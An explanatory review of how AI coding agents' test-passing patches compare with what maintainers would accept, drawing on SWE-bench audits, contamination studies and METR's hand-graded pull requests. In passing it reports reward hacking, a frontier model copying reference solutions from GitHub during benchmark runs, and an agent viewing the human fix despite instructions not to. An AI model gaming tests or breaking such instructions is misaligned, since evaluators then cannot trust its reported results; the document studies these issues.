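# The gap between AI work that passes automated tests and work that people would accept

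## How tests grade AI work and how people accept it

AI systems that write software usually get their scores from an automated grader, a program that scores work without human judgment. The grader typically runs a set of tests, and the code passes if all the tests pass. Maintainers, the people who are responsible for a software project and decide which changes it accepts, apply a different standard. They read the proposed code, consider whether it does the right thing and whether the project can maintain it for years, and often send it back. The two standards frequently lead to different verdicts on the same work. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests of a popular benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even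 after METR allowed for the noise in their decisions.

The size of this gap matters to anyone who treats a benchmark score as a measure of usefulness. Two other questions need their own evidence: whether the gap is widening or closing, and whether it reflects things that models cannot do or only how people asked for the work and graded it.

### From issue to merge

Much of the evidence comes from open-source software, where the steps between a problem and an accepted change are public. For example, a user of scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, noticed that one of its text-processing tools accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it. The user opened an issue (a public bug report or feature request) and ended it by asking whether they had missed something. Whoever picked up the issue first had to decide whether this was a bug.

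A contributor who takes on an issue writes a patch (a set of code edits) and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change for others to review before it enters the project. According to scikit-learn's *Contributing* guide, the discussion on the issue should already have settled on a plan by then, and the patch should leave unrelated lines alone. A bug fix should include new tests that fail on the existing code and pass on the repaired code. The contributor should also document the change and add a changelog entry if users are likely to notice it.

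Next, servers install the software in several configurations and run the project's tests on the new code, a practice developers call continuous integration. One of scikit-learn's automated checks fails if no test covers the newly added lines.

Then people read the patch. On GitHub, which hosts scikit-learn, a reviewer can comment, approve the change, or request changes that the author should make first, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews* page. Two core developers must approve a pull request before anyone merges it, which means accepting it into scikit-learn's main code. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, a person who assigns an issue to Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, also cannot approve the pull request that Copilot then opens.

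Requests for changes are a normal part of this process, and a patch often looks different by the end. The fix for `copy` deprecated the setting instead of making it work, and warned users that `copy` had no effect and would be removed in a later version. OpenAI recounted in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that the contributors settled on the warning's wording only through discussion on the pull request. Developers call a change mergeable when a maintainer could merge it without substantial further work. Few first drafts need to meet that standard, because the author can normally revise them.

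### What unit tests can and cannot specify

A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. An invented example shows how far this goes. Suppose a shop's software has a function, `price_text`, that turns a number into text for a receipt. An issue reports that it prints 5 as "5" and 12.5 as "12.5", where customers expect "5.00" and "12.50". The tests for the fix check those two inputs. An agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can carry out a task by itself, submits this:

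```python
def price_text(amount):
    text = str(amount)
    if "." not in text:
        return text + ".00"
    return text + "0"
```

Both tests pass, but a reviewer would reject the patch at a glance because it changes the output for a price of 3.99 from "3.99" to "3.990".

The usual remedy for this sort of error is to add a test, in this case for 3.99. Suppose the agent then adds a third branch that leaves two-decimal amounts alone, so ordinary prices all come out right. The reviewer may still reject the change because the project already has a function that formats amounts for invoices, and now two pieces of code do the same job. When the shop starts to sell in yen, which has no cents, a developer will have to find and change both. A test that compares outputs cannot detect this problem, since the duplicated code and the clean code produce the same outputs.

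Tests can also be too strict. The test that came with the `copy` fix passes only if the code raises a deprecation warning in exactly the agreed words. It was a sensible check on the change the contributors had chosen, but a programmer who has read only the issue would find it nearly impossible to pass. OpenAI has made the same point about coding benchmarks in general, arguing that contributors write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change and have no reason to write tests that any valid solution would pass.

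A grader produces a false positive when it passes work that is wrong or unacceptable, like the first version of `price_text`. It produces a false negative when it fails valid work, such as a patch that makes `copy` do what its name implies. False positives raise a benchmark score relative to the share of work that people would accept, and false negatives lower it.

### How SWE-bench Verified turns merged changes into tasks

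METR took its test-passing patches from SWE-bench Verified, a standard measure of AI coding ability for about two years. To build its parent benchmark, *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and dropped any task that failed to install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

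For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and returns a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model was not given. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the real fix, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the real fix, so they check whether the patch breaks something that worked before. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. A patch succeeds only if every test in both groups passes. The human-written patch that the maintainers merged, called the golden patch, is the reference solution, but a model's patch need not resemble it. The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

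OpenAI suspected that many of the other tasks were unfair. It hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of them, with three people rating each task on a four-point severity scale. If any rater found a serious fault in the issue's description or in the tests, OpenAI discarded the task. This removed about 68% of the tasks, and OpenAI selected the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

In this screening, the developers had to rate whether the tests would reject valid solutions, but they could report tests that a bad solution could pass only in a free-text field for other problems. One would therefore expect the screening to have removed many false negatives and left most of the false positives. A small check by METR fits the first part of that expectation. Maintainers reviewed patches that the grader had failed, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. However,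 OpenAI's later audit found flawed tests in many of the tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the screening was far from complete.

The tasks are also small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, reported that annotators expected an experienced engineer to finish about 90% of them in under an hour. Nearly half come from the web framework Django, and 87% are bug fixes. The requirement that each task come from a merged change with its own tests favours contained bugs. Screening then removed issues with unclear scope, which make up a good deal of everyday engineering.

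Models now resolve nearly all of the benchmark's tasks. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% in August 2024. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, as of September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 stood at 97.0% and two other models were above 96%. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026, citing the flawed tests and evidence that models had seen some of the solutions in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) treats the episode as a reason not to trust any leaderboard that lacks a published audit trail. The old tasks are still useful for studying acceptance, because each has a solution that maintainers merged and some of the projects' current maintainers are willing to review new attempts.

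### Four reasons to reject work that passed

Reviewers turn down test-passing patches for reasons that differ in seriousness and in what they reveal about the model.

The most serious problem is a hidden functional error, where the patch does not resolve the issue or resolves it only for the inputs that the tests cover, as with the price of 3.99. Better tests can catch these errors, but someone has to spend time writing them.

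A patch may also resolve the issue but break other code. The pass-to-pass tests are meant to catch this, but SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original contributor changed. Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues, who ran the projects' full test suites on model-written patches and found that some patches broke features elsewhere.

Whether agents include tests or documentation depends heavily on their instructions. scikit-learn's rules require a test with every bug fix, but the agents on SWE-bench weren't told to write tests, so METR told its maintainers to overlook missing ones. This favored the agents by waiving a requirement that human contributors have to meet, but penalizing them for the omission would have measured the prompt more than the model.

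Finally, code that works may still be verbose, at odds with the project's conventions, or hard to change later. Automated tools can enforce formatting, but competent reviewers differ on whether a design will cause trouble in two years. METR's maintainers accepted only about 68% of the golden patches when they saw them without labels, although their own projects had merged every one. METR uses this share, the golden baseline, to adjust the agents' results for reviewer noise.

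A wrong answer to a clearly written issue is fairly good evidence that the model could not solve it, at least on that attempt. A style violation is harder to interpret, because the agent might follow the project's conventions if someone pointed them out. METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that its results show a fundamental limit on capability. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise after review.

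### Why training on checkable rewards might widen the gap

Developers also use tests to train coding models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) describes a coding model that the company trained with "pure reinforcement learning" on top of an existing model, Kimi K3. Tests are a convenient way to score attempts because a computer can run them millions of times, and no team of maintainers could review that many patches.

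Suppose `price_text` is a training task. The clean solution, the one that duplicates existing code, and the one that fails on 3.99 all pass the tests, so they all get the same full reward. Wherever such a shortcut is easier to find than a real fix, training will tend to make it more common. Pass rates would then rise faster than the share of patches a maintainer would merge.

This argument is based on how the training works, and it might not hold in practice. The skills that help a model pass tests, such as understanding how a large codebase fits together, plausibly also help it write acceptable code. Developers can also reward other things, for instance by grading attempts against a rubric, a written list of criteria that can include style. METR's results vary by model and are consistent with both views. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the improvement was mostly in code quality,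 yet GPT-5, released between the two, was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. METR considers its evidence that the gap is widening to be weak.

### The 50% time horizon

Benchmark percentages are hard to turn into forecasts because they cannot go above 100, and 97% on one set of tasks has no obvious relation to 40% on a harder set. The time horizon is meant to avoid these problems by measuring a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

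METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt well over a hundred tasks, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI agent six times on every task and records how often the agent succeeds. Agents generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a smooth curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

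A horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an insider.

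Forecasters like the measure because it puts models from 2019 onwards on one scale, and growth on that scale has been fairly regular. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A forecaster can extend the curve to estimate when agents might manage tasks that take a person a week or a month. In practice, a shortage of long tasks limits this, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

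The forecast also depends on what counts as success. METR chose tasks with clear criteria that a program can score. Its staff review runs flagged for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score without doing the intended work, but this check is much less demanding than a maintainer's review. METR acknowledges that agents do substantially worse when people grade the work as a whole. If success required a maintainer's acceptance, the success rate would be lower at every task length where reviewers reject some of the passing work, and it would fall to 50% at a shorter task length. The size of that shift depends on the rejection rate and on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls gradually, even a modest loss of accepted work moves the 50% point a long way.

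## Audits of what benchmark tests miss and wrongly reject

The simplest reason for a maintainer to reject a patch that passes the tests is that the code does not work. Researchers can measure how often passing patches are broken, without judging style, by checking whether they behave like the golden patch. They can also look for working code that the tests wrongly reject. Studies have examined both errors in SWE-bench Verified and in a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

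### Wrong patches that passed

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) rechecked 877 patches from three agents, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They first ran each project's whole test suite, not just the test files that the benchmark uses. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the golden patch passed. These failures alone lowered the agents' average score by 4.5 percentage points.

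Even a full test suite contains only the tests that somebody thought to write, so Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a program that searches for behaviour in which two patches differ. It traces which functions call the changed code, gives a language model that code and both patches, and prompts it for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times per patch to remove tests whose results vary by chance. PatchDiff found a difference from the golden patch in 29.6% of the passing patches.

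A difference is not always an error, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide on the other 51 because the behaviour in question was not specified in the issue. In one issue, for instance, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure in Python's own storage format. The agent's patch left the reloaded figure without its drawing canvas, while the golden patch kept the canvas available, and it is unclear from the issue which the user needs.

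Wang and colleagues estimated from the 22 wrong patches that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by 6.4 points on average. This estimate treats the 51 undecided patches as correct. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

One of the 22 involves SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics that lets users switch off automatic evaluation. With evaluation off, creating the point (1, 2) failed with an error about imaginary coordinates. This happened because the library checked each coordinate with a function that extracts the imaginary part, and with evaluation off, the function's result counted as "true" for every number. The golden patch explicitly checks whether the imaginary part is zero. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. This makes the point (1, 2) work and passes the benchmark's tests, but the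 library then also accepts points with imaginary coordinates, which it should reject.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect with a similar idea. The researchers had GPT-4o write extra tests, ran them on the golden patch and on passing patches from the public leaderboard, and read the cases where the results differed. This exposed inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. Agents had passed those 26 tasks with 584 patches, of which 92 were wrong. The researchers also repaired the program that reads the test logs, which had garbled the names of tests whose output ran over two lines. This repair revealed 79 wrong patches. Together, the two corrections lowered the top score from 55.0% to 53.6% and changed 11 of the 45 places on the leaderboard.

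Both studies describe agents from around the end of 2024, and a later study suggests that they missed many faulty patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to plant subtle faults in golden patches so that the faulty versions still passed the existing tests, and then to write new tests that caught them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, collected at the end of 2025. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The older UTBoost tests lowered the same agents' scores by only 0.7 points on average. The higher error rate in the newer study is therefore due in large part to a more thorough search, and is poor evidence that agents have become worse.

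Stronger tests can also be unfair. In 53 tasks the new tests required details specific to the golden patch, and the researchers had to loosen them. Leaving those tasks out lowers the rejected share to 15%. Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. In one Django task, 25 patches failed because they could not handle a database password stored as a number instead of text, which only some reviewers would call a bug. The golden patch converts the password to text, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, is only a request to change how Django starts the PostgreSQL client.

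Roughly 11 to 20% of passing patches from agents up to the end of 2025 were functionally wrong. That is well below the share METR's maintainers would have rejected, which was about half, although the agents and tasks differed.

### Valid patches that failed

In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for a very capable person.

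In 49 of the 82, the tests require implementation details that the issue never mentions. OpenAI calls such tests narrow. One issue is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes, to use type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). The human contributor wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. A patch that reads type hints correctly but gives its helper a different name fails at the import, before any test checks its behavior.

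Another 26 tasks have what OpenAI calls wide tests, which check behaviour beyond what the issue describes. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the benchmark's description covers only the last. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Narrow and wide tests are both too strict, so they produce false negatives. OpenAI could learn little from the audit about tests that are too loose, because it had selected tasks that a model kept failing.

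The 59.4% is far higher than the 5 to 10% of tasks that Brand and Denain estimated were flawed in a 2025 review for the research group Epoch AI, mostly because OpenAI's figure is a share of the 138 tasks it audited and theirs is a share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full 500, and it did not audit the other 362. Brand and Denain started with 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, checked 40, and found 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave them about 6% of the benchmark. They reached 10% by assuming a similar rate among tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved.

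The rest of the discrepancy comes from how the tasks were reviewed. Brand and Denain rejected 35% of the hard tasks they checked, and OpenAI rejected 59%. At a 35% rate, OpenAI would have counted about 48 flawed tasks, just under 10% of the benchmark. OpenAI had six engineers review each task, and they probably noticed faults that a smaller review missed. Brand and Denain are unlikely to have used a more lenient standard, since they say they judged strictly to get an upper bound. Epoch AI's benchmark page now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", though it still cites the 5 to 10% estimate.

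Neither estimate is meant to cover loose tests, which seem to be more widespread. The strengthened tests in *SWE-ABS* caught at least one bad patch in 251 of the 500 tasks. The share of flawed tasks also does not give the share of wrong verdicts, because an agent can fail an unfair test with a patch that was wrong anyway. This may be why METR's maintainers so rarely found valid work among the failed patches they checked.

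### Solutions that models remember

An unfair test is much easier to pass for a model that has already learned what the test requires. OpenAI found signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, Django's tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, although the issue does not explicitly specify it. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

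This problem is called contamination, which means that the model's training data included the benchmark's problems or solutions. To check for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced the golden patch or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote out the corrected line of code when given only a task's identifier. OpenAI did not report how many tasks were affected.

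Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this leakage in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They revealed each issue piece by piece to a model that had no access to the code, and human experts noted any specific details the model produced before being told them. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear evidence of leakage. That figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which a programmer who knows Django well might also do. In more than 18% of the tasks, the model recovered lines of the fix or details of the tests, which is harder to explain without memory.

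The same researchers then disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, and reordering and rewriting code without changing what it did. Pass rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same disguise left pass rates intact on tasks created after the models' release, so it does not seem to make tasks harder in itself. Part of the drop may come from losing ordinary familiarity with a famous project, which human maintainers also have. But a company that runs an agent on its private code cannot count on the agent having that familiarity.

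Contamination probably also helps explain the high scores on a benchmark with this many unfair tasks. Claude Opus 5's score of 97.0% leaves about 15 of the 500 tasks unsolved, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found extremely difficult or impossible. Besides remembering solutions, the model may be good at guessing what a project would call a function.

### The same faults in SWE-Bench Pro

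When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The public part of that benchmark has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and each task includes a problem description and written requirements. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit this benchmark too.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks in a coding benchmark as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation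 of the benchmark.

Unlike the February audit, this one counted loose tests. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review did so in 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two. Loose tests are probably easier to overlook because nothing visibly fails, whereas the other faults (overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions) mostly cause valid work to fail.

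A repair of the benchmark in October gives more direct evidence of how these faults affect scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Of these, 223 needed changes only to grading files, such as a script that ran far more tests than necessary, so 480 is not a count of wrong grades. Other repairs made a large difference. One task asked for a list of the applications installed on a Mac, using the folder's name where an application's own name could not be read. Agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample", and no agent had passed. After the researchers added the missing rule to the instructions, all five systems they tried passed the unchanged test. They checked 18 tasks that every earlier configuration had failed, and with repaired instructions the leading systems now all solve 15 of them.

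The researchers also found tests that were too loose. One task is to add a cache, which stores results for reuse, to flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that stores nothing passes. The researchers discarded this task and 32 others with inadequate tests.

Some agents had also looked up the answers. During the repair, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. It still solved only 237 of them once they blocked its access. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain, with that access blocked.

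Tests written specifically for a benchmark can also accept incomplete work. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-Bench Pro trials it reviewed. Its own benchmark, DeepSWE, uses checks written by hand for each task. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of 106 DeepSWE tasks. In 36 of them, the reference solution still received full marks after one of its pieces was removed. Not every piece of a patch is essential, but a third of the tasks is a large share.

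Unfair tests also appear in training data. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train agents, and concluded that the tests in 1,091 of them reject a reasonable alternative fix. AI models judged what counted as reasonable, so the number is uncertain. An agent trained on such tasks gets no reward for some of its valid work, and may instead learn to guess what the hidden tests check.

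### How the two errors combine in one score

False positives raise a score and false negatives lower it, so a score that contains both can be close to right or far off. The number of patches that work is the number that passed, minus the false positives, plus the false negatives. In a hypothetical case, two models attempt 500 tasks, 11% of passing patches are wrong, as Wang and colleagues estimated, and 20% of failing patches are valid, which is an invented figure.

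| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that pass | 300 | 480 |
| False positives (11% of passes) | 33 | 53 |
| Patches that fail | 200 | 20 |
| False negatives (20% of failures) | 40 | 4 |
| Patches that really work | 307 | 431 |
| Benchmark score | 60.0% | 96.0% |
| Share that really works | 61.4% | 86.2% |

The grader got 73 of the weaker model's 500 patches wrong, but the model's score is almost right because the false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. The stronger model's score is almost ten points too high. Only 20 of its patches failed, so at most 20 can be false negatives, while its false positives have grown with the number of passes. The benchmark also shows the stronger model 36 points ahead of the weaker one, when the real lead is about 25.

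The calculation assumes that the same proportion of each model's passing patches is wrong. The proportion might well be lower for a better model, but the audits don't show whether it is, because they used different tests on different generations of agents. Either way, a model that scores 97% can have lost at most three points to unfair tests, while it could have gained far more than that from loose ones.

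## Eighteen open-source tasks graded by tests and by hand

Audits that compare the behaviour of two patches cannot detect missing tests, poor documentation or code that is hard to maintain. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 reports a small experiment that looked for these problems. An agent attempted 18 real issues, and METR graded its work both with the human contributors' tests and by reading it. The agent passed the tests fairly often, but none of the pull requests METR's staff read was mergeable.

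### The issues and the agent

Fifteen of the issues come from stdlib, a library of mathematical and other basic functions for JavaScript, and three come from Hypothesis, a Python tool that generates inputs for tests. All 18 came from an earlier trial in which experienced contributors recorded their working times. These issues took them between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. METR considered only issues for which the contributor had written unit tests, and it started with the shortest.

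In its later study with maintainers, METR (2026) reported that the changes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 for the golden patches it sampled from SWE-bench Verified. Supporting material probably accounts for much of the difference. Each stdlib package has its own folders for speed benchmarks, documentation and examples, and the documentation includes help text and definitions of the types of value a function accepts. A new 40-line function therefore needs several other files, and an agent can get any of them wrong.

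METR gave the issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of early 2025, in a basic setup with tools to view, search and edit files and to run Python and shell commands. For each issue, the agent started with a working copy of the project from just before the human fix and could not see the contributor's tests. METR told it to resolve the issue, test the solution, run the project's style checks if there were any, and open a pull request. METR's staff read all 18 issues and judged that a contributor could solve them without private knowledge, since both projects hold their discussions in public.

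The agent had internet access but was instructed not to look at later versions of the code. In several runs it found the human pull request on GitHub anyway. METR excluded those runs, checked all the other runs on the same issues, and excluded a few more.

### Fifteen pull requests reviewed by hand

A run passed the automated grading only if it passed every test in the human pull request. The agent's success rate was 38% (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points). METR then picked one run per issue at random and had time to review 15 of the 18.

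The reviewers checked each pull request for five faults. The first three were missing or incorrect core functionality, inadequate tests for major parts, and key documentation that was missing or below the project's standard. The fourth was formatting or typing errors, including anything reported by a linter, a program that checks code for style and common mistakes. The fifth was any other quality problem that would probably block a merge, such as verbose or brittle code. A pull request counted as mergeable only if it had none of these faults.

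| Fault | Runs that passed the tests (4) | Runs that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | 25% | 100% |
| Test coverage | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Linting, formatting or typing | 75% | 73% |
| Other code quality | 50% | 64% |

The documentation figure for the failing runs leaves out two issues that needed no documentation.

Four of the 15 reviewed runs (27%) passed the tests, and none of the 15 were mergeable. These are the fair figures to compare, because the 38% comes from a larger set of runs. One of the four passing runs was functionally wrong, like the broken patches that Wang and colleagues found in SWE-bench Verified. The other three worked but fell short in other ways.

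All 15 runs had at least three of the five kinds of fault, and three had all five. None would have been mergeable even if METR had waived the requirements for tests and documentation. Faults other than those in core functionality were about as common in runs that passed the tests as in runs that failed. The tests therefore seem to have given little information about the other four categories, though with so few runs a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

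### A correct function with four faults

One of the passing runs illustrates these faults. A family emoji looks like one character, but a computer stores it as several characters joined together. The visible unit is called a grapheme cluster. JavaScript's built-in `slice` counts the stored pieces, so it can split the emoji. The task in the stdlib issue was to write a function, `sliceGraphemeClusters`, that takes a string and two positions and cuts only between clusters.

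The contributor wrote 26 tests for the function, with inputs that include empty strings, Hindi and Chinese text, emoji with different skin tones, and negative positions, which count from the end of the string. The agent's function passed them all, which METR considers strong evidence that it is correct.

Both versions have to count the clusters in the string:

```javascript
// Human contributor
numClusters = numGraphemeClusters( str );

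// Agent
breaks = findAllBreaks( str );
count = breaks.length + 1;
```

The contributor called stdlib's existing `numGraphemeClusters` function. The agent wrote its own helper, `findAllBreaks`, which lists the positions in the string where one cluster ends and the next begins. Merging the agent's code would have left stdlib with two pieces of code for counting clusters.

The agent's function also begins by checking that all three inputs have the right type. METR calls these checks redundant, and the contributor's version has none. A few lines later, the agent's code returns an empty string if the count is zero. The count can never be zero, because the code has just added one to the length of a list. This check does no harm when the function runs, but the next person to edit the code has to work out why it is there.

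The reviewer marked only the core functionality as sound. The tests the agent wrote were inadequate, the documentation and formatting were below standard, and the code was too verbose. METR estimated that a person could have fixed all of this in 15 minutes.

### How much the zero can support

With only four passing runs, the estimate that none are mergeable is very uncertain. If half of all such pull requests were mergeable, four in a row would be unmergeable about 6% of the time. METR first published a chart that showed no margin of error for the zero, and replaced it the next day. The result does not clearly conflict with the later maintainer study, in which roughly half of the passing patches were acceptable, especially since those patches were much smaller.

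The failing runs add some evidence. Each of the 15 pull requests had at least three faults, so each had at least two besides any error in core functionality and would have been unmergeable even with working code. If passing runs are no tidier than failing ones, all 15 count as evidence about tidiness. If at least one in five pull requests were clean, the chance of finding none in a set of 15 would be less than 4%. The table is consistent with passing runs being no tidier than failing ones, but it is too small to establish this.

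The reviewers were METR staff who knew that an AI had written the code, and they did not review any human pull requests with the same checklist. It is therefore unclear how many of the contributors' own changes would have passed without a fault. Random disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to explain the zero. Even reviewers who accepted good work only 68% of the time, as the maintainers later did with golden patches, would reject four good pull requests in a row only about 1% of the time. However, a checklist that was consistently too strict could explain the zero.

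In at least one case the reviewer was lenient about differences from the human solution. Another stdlib issue is a request for `forEach`, a function that applies a given operation to every element of an array. The agent's version skips empty slots and returns the array at the end, and the contributor's version does neither. The issue does not specify which behaviour is right, and no test covers it. METR did not count either difference as a fault in core functionality.

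Both projects are demanding. In stdlib's *Contribution Guidelines*, the maintainers ask for tests with every bug fix and feature, refuse any pull request with lint errors, and warn that automated checks cannot capture all of the project's conventions. Hypothesis has a build command that checks whether its tests exercise 100% of the code. METR expects that agents may do better on the many projects that ask for less. It thinks it somewhat unlikely that documentation and readable code will matter less once agents do more of the engineering, because both seem useful in any project that grows large and complex.

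The choice of issues probably favoured the agent. Each issue came with tests, as in SWE-bench, so the work tended to be clearly defined, and METR took the shorter issues first.

The agent's instructions are the best evidence on whether the faults reflect a lack of ability. METR spent a few hours refining them, mainly the parts about testing and version control. METR did not ask for documentation in the project or tests in the project's own format, but did ask the agent to add any scripts it used for testing, which a maintainer might well want removed. The poor documentation and some of the weak testing may therefore come largely from the prompt. The formatting or typing errors in 11 of the 15 pull requests are harder to excuse, because METR had instructed the agent to run the project's checks.

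The agent had one attempt and no feedback, as in the later maintainer study. METR describes the agent's progress on documentation, tests and style as decent but incomplete. It thinks project-specific prompts might close part of the gap, and that training might close more if AI graders can reliably reward these qualities. The study covers only one model, so it gives no evidence on whether later models have closed the gap.

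### Repair time

A pull request counts as not mergeable whether it lacks a paragraph of documentation or needs a complete rewrite, so METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each one mergeable. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 pull requests and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, each of which needed at least 15 minutes. The 11 that had failed the tests therefore averaged about 48 minutes. The issues had taken their original contributors 1.3 hours on average, so making a passing pull request mergeable would take about a third of that time.

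The true share may be higher, because the 1.3 hours is an average over all the issues and agents generally do better on shorter tasks. If the four passing runs were on shorter issues, 26 minutes is more than a third of the time those issues had taken.

Repair times also rank the work differently from the test results. In one Hypothesis issue, a user wanted Hypothesis to generate examples for a type alias, which is a new name for an existing type, just as it does for the underlying type. The agent made this work with a short addition, but its code ignored any custom way of generating examples that users had registered for a particular alias, so it failed two of the tests. METR estimated that this pull request needed 20 minutes of repair and that the `forEach` pull request, which passed its tests, needed 30. A benchmark would give the first no credit and the second full credit, although the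 first was closer to a merge by this measure.

Counting faults is not a good substitute. `sliceGraphemeClusters` had more faults than any other passing run, and its repair estimate was the shortest.

METR stresses that all of these times are rough guesses. Nobody repaired the code and timed the work. The reviewers had the human pull request as a model of the finished product, which a developer with a new issue does not have. Fifteen minutes seems optimistic for someone who has to rewrite part of a function and bring its tests and documentation up to standard. The estimates are also for fixing the code, so they probably leave out the time a developer needs to read it and find what is wrong.

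### The slowdown in METR's developer trial

The 18 issues came from a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

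This was puzzling because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. Many of the tasks in the trial were about that long. One possible explanation was that real issues are much harder for a model than benchmark tasks of the same length. The 38% pass rate is evidence against this, since a model with a one-hour horizon should succeed on somewhat less than half of tasks that average 1.3 hours. METR concluded that the model could often write the core of a solution, and that the other requirements for a merge help explain why the model's work did not save developers time.

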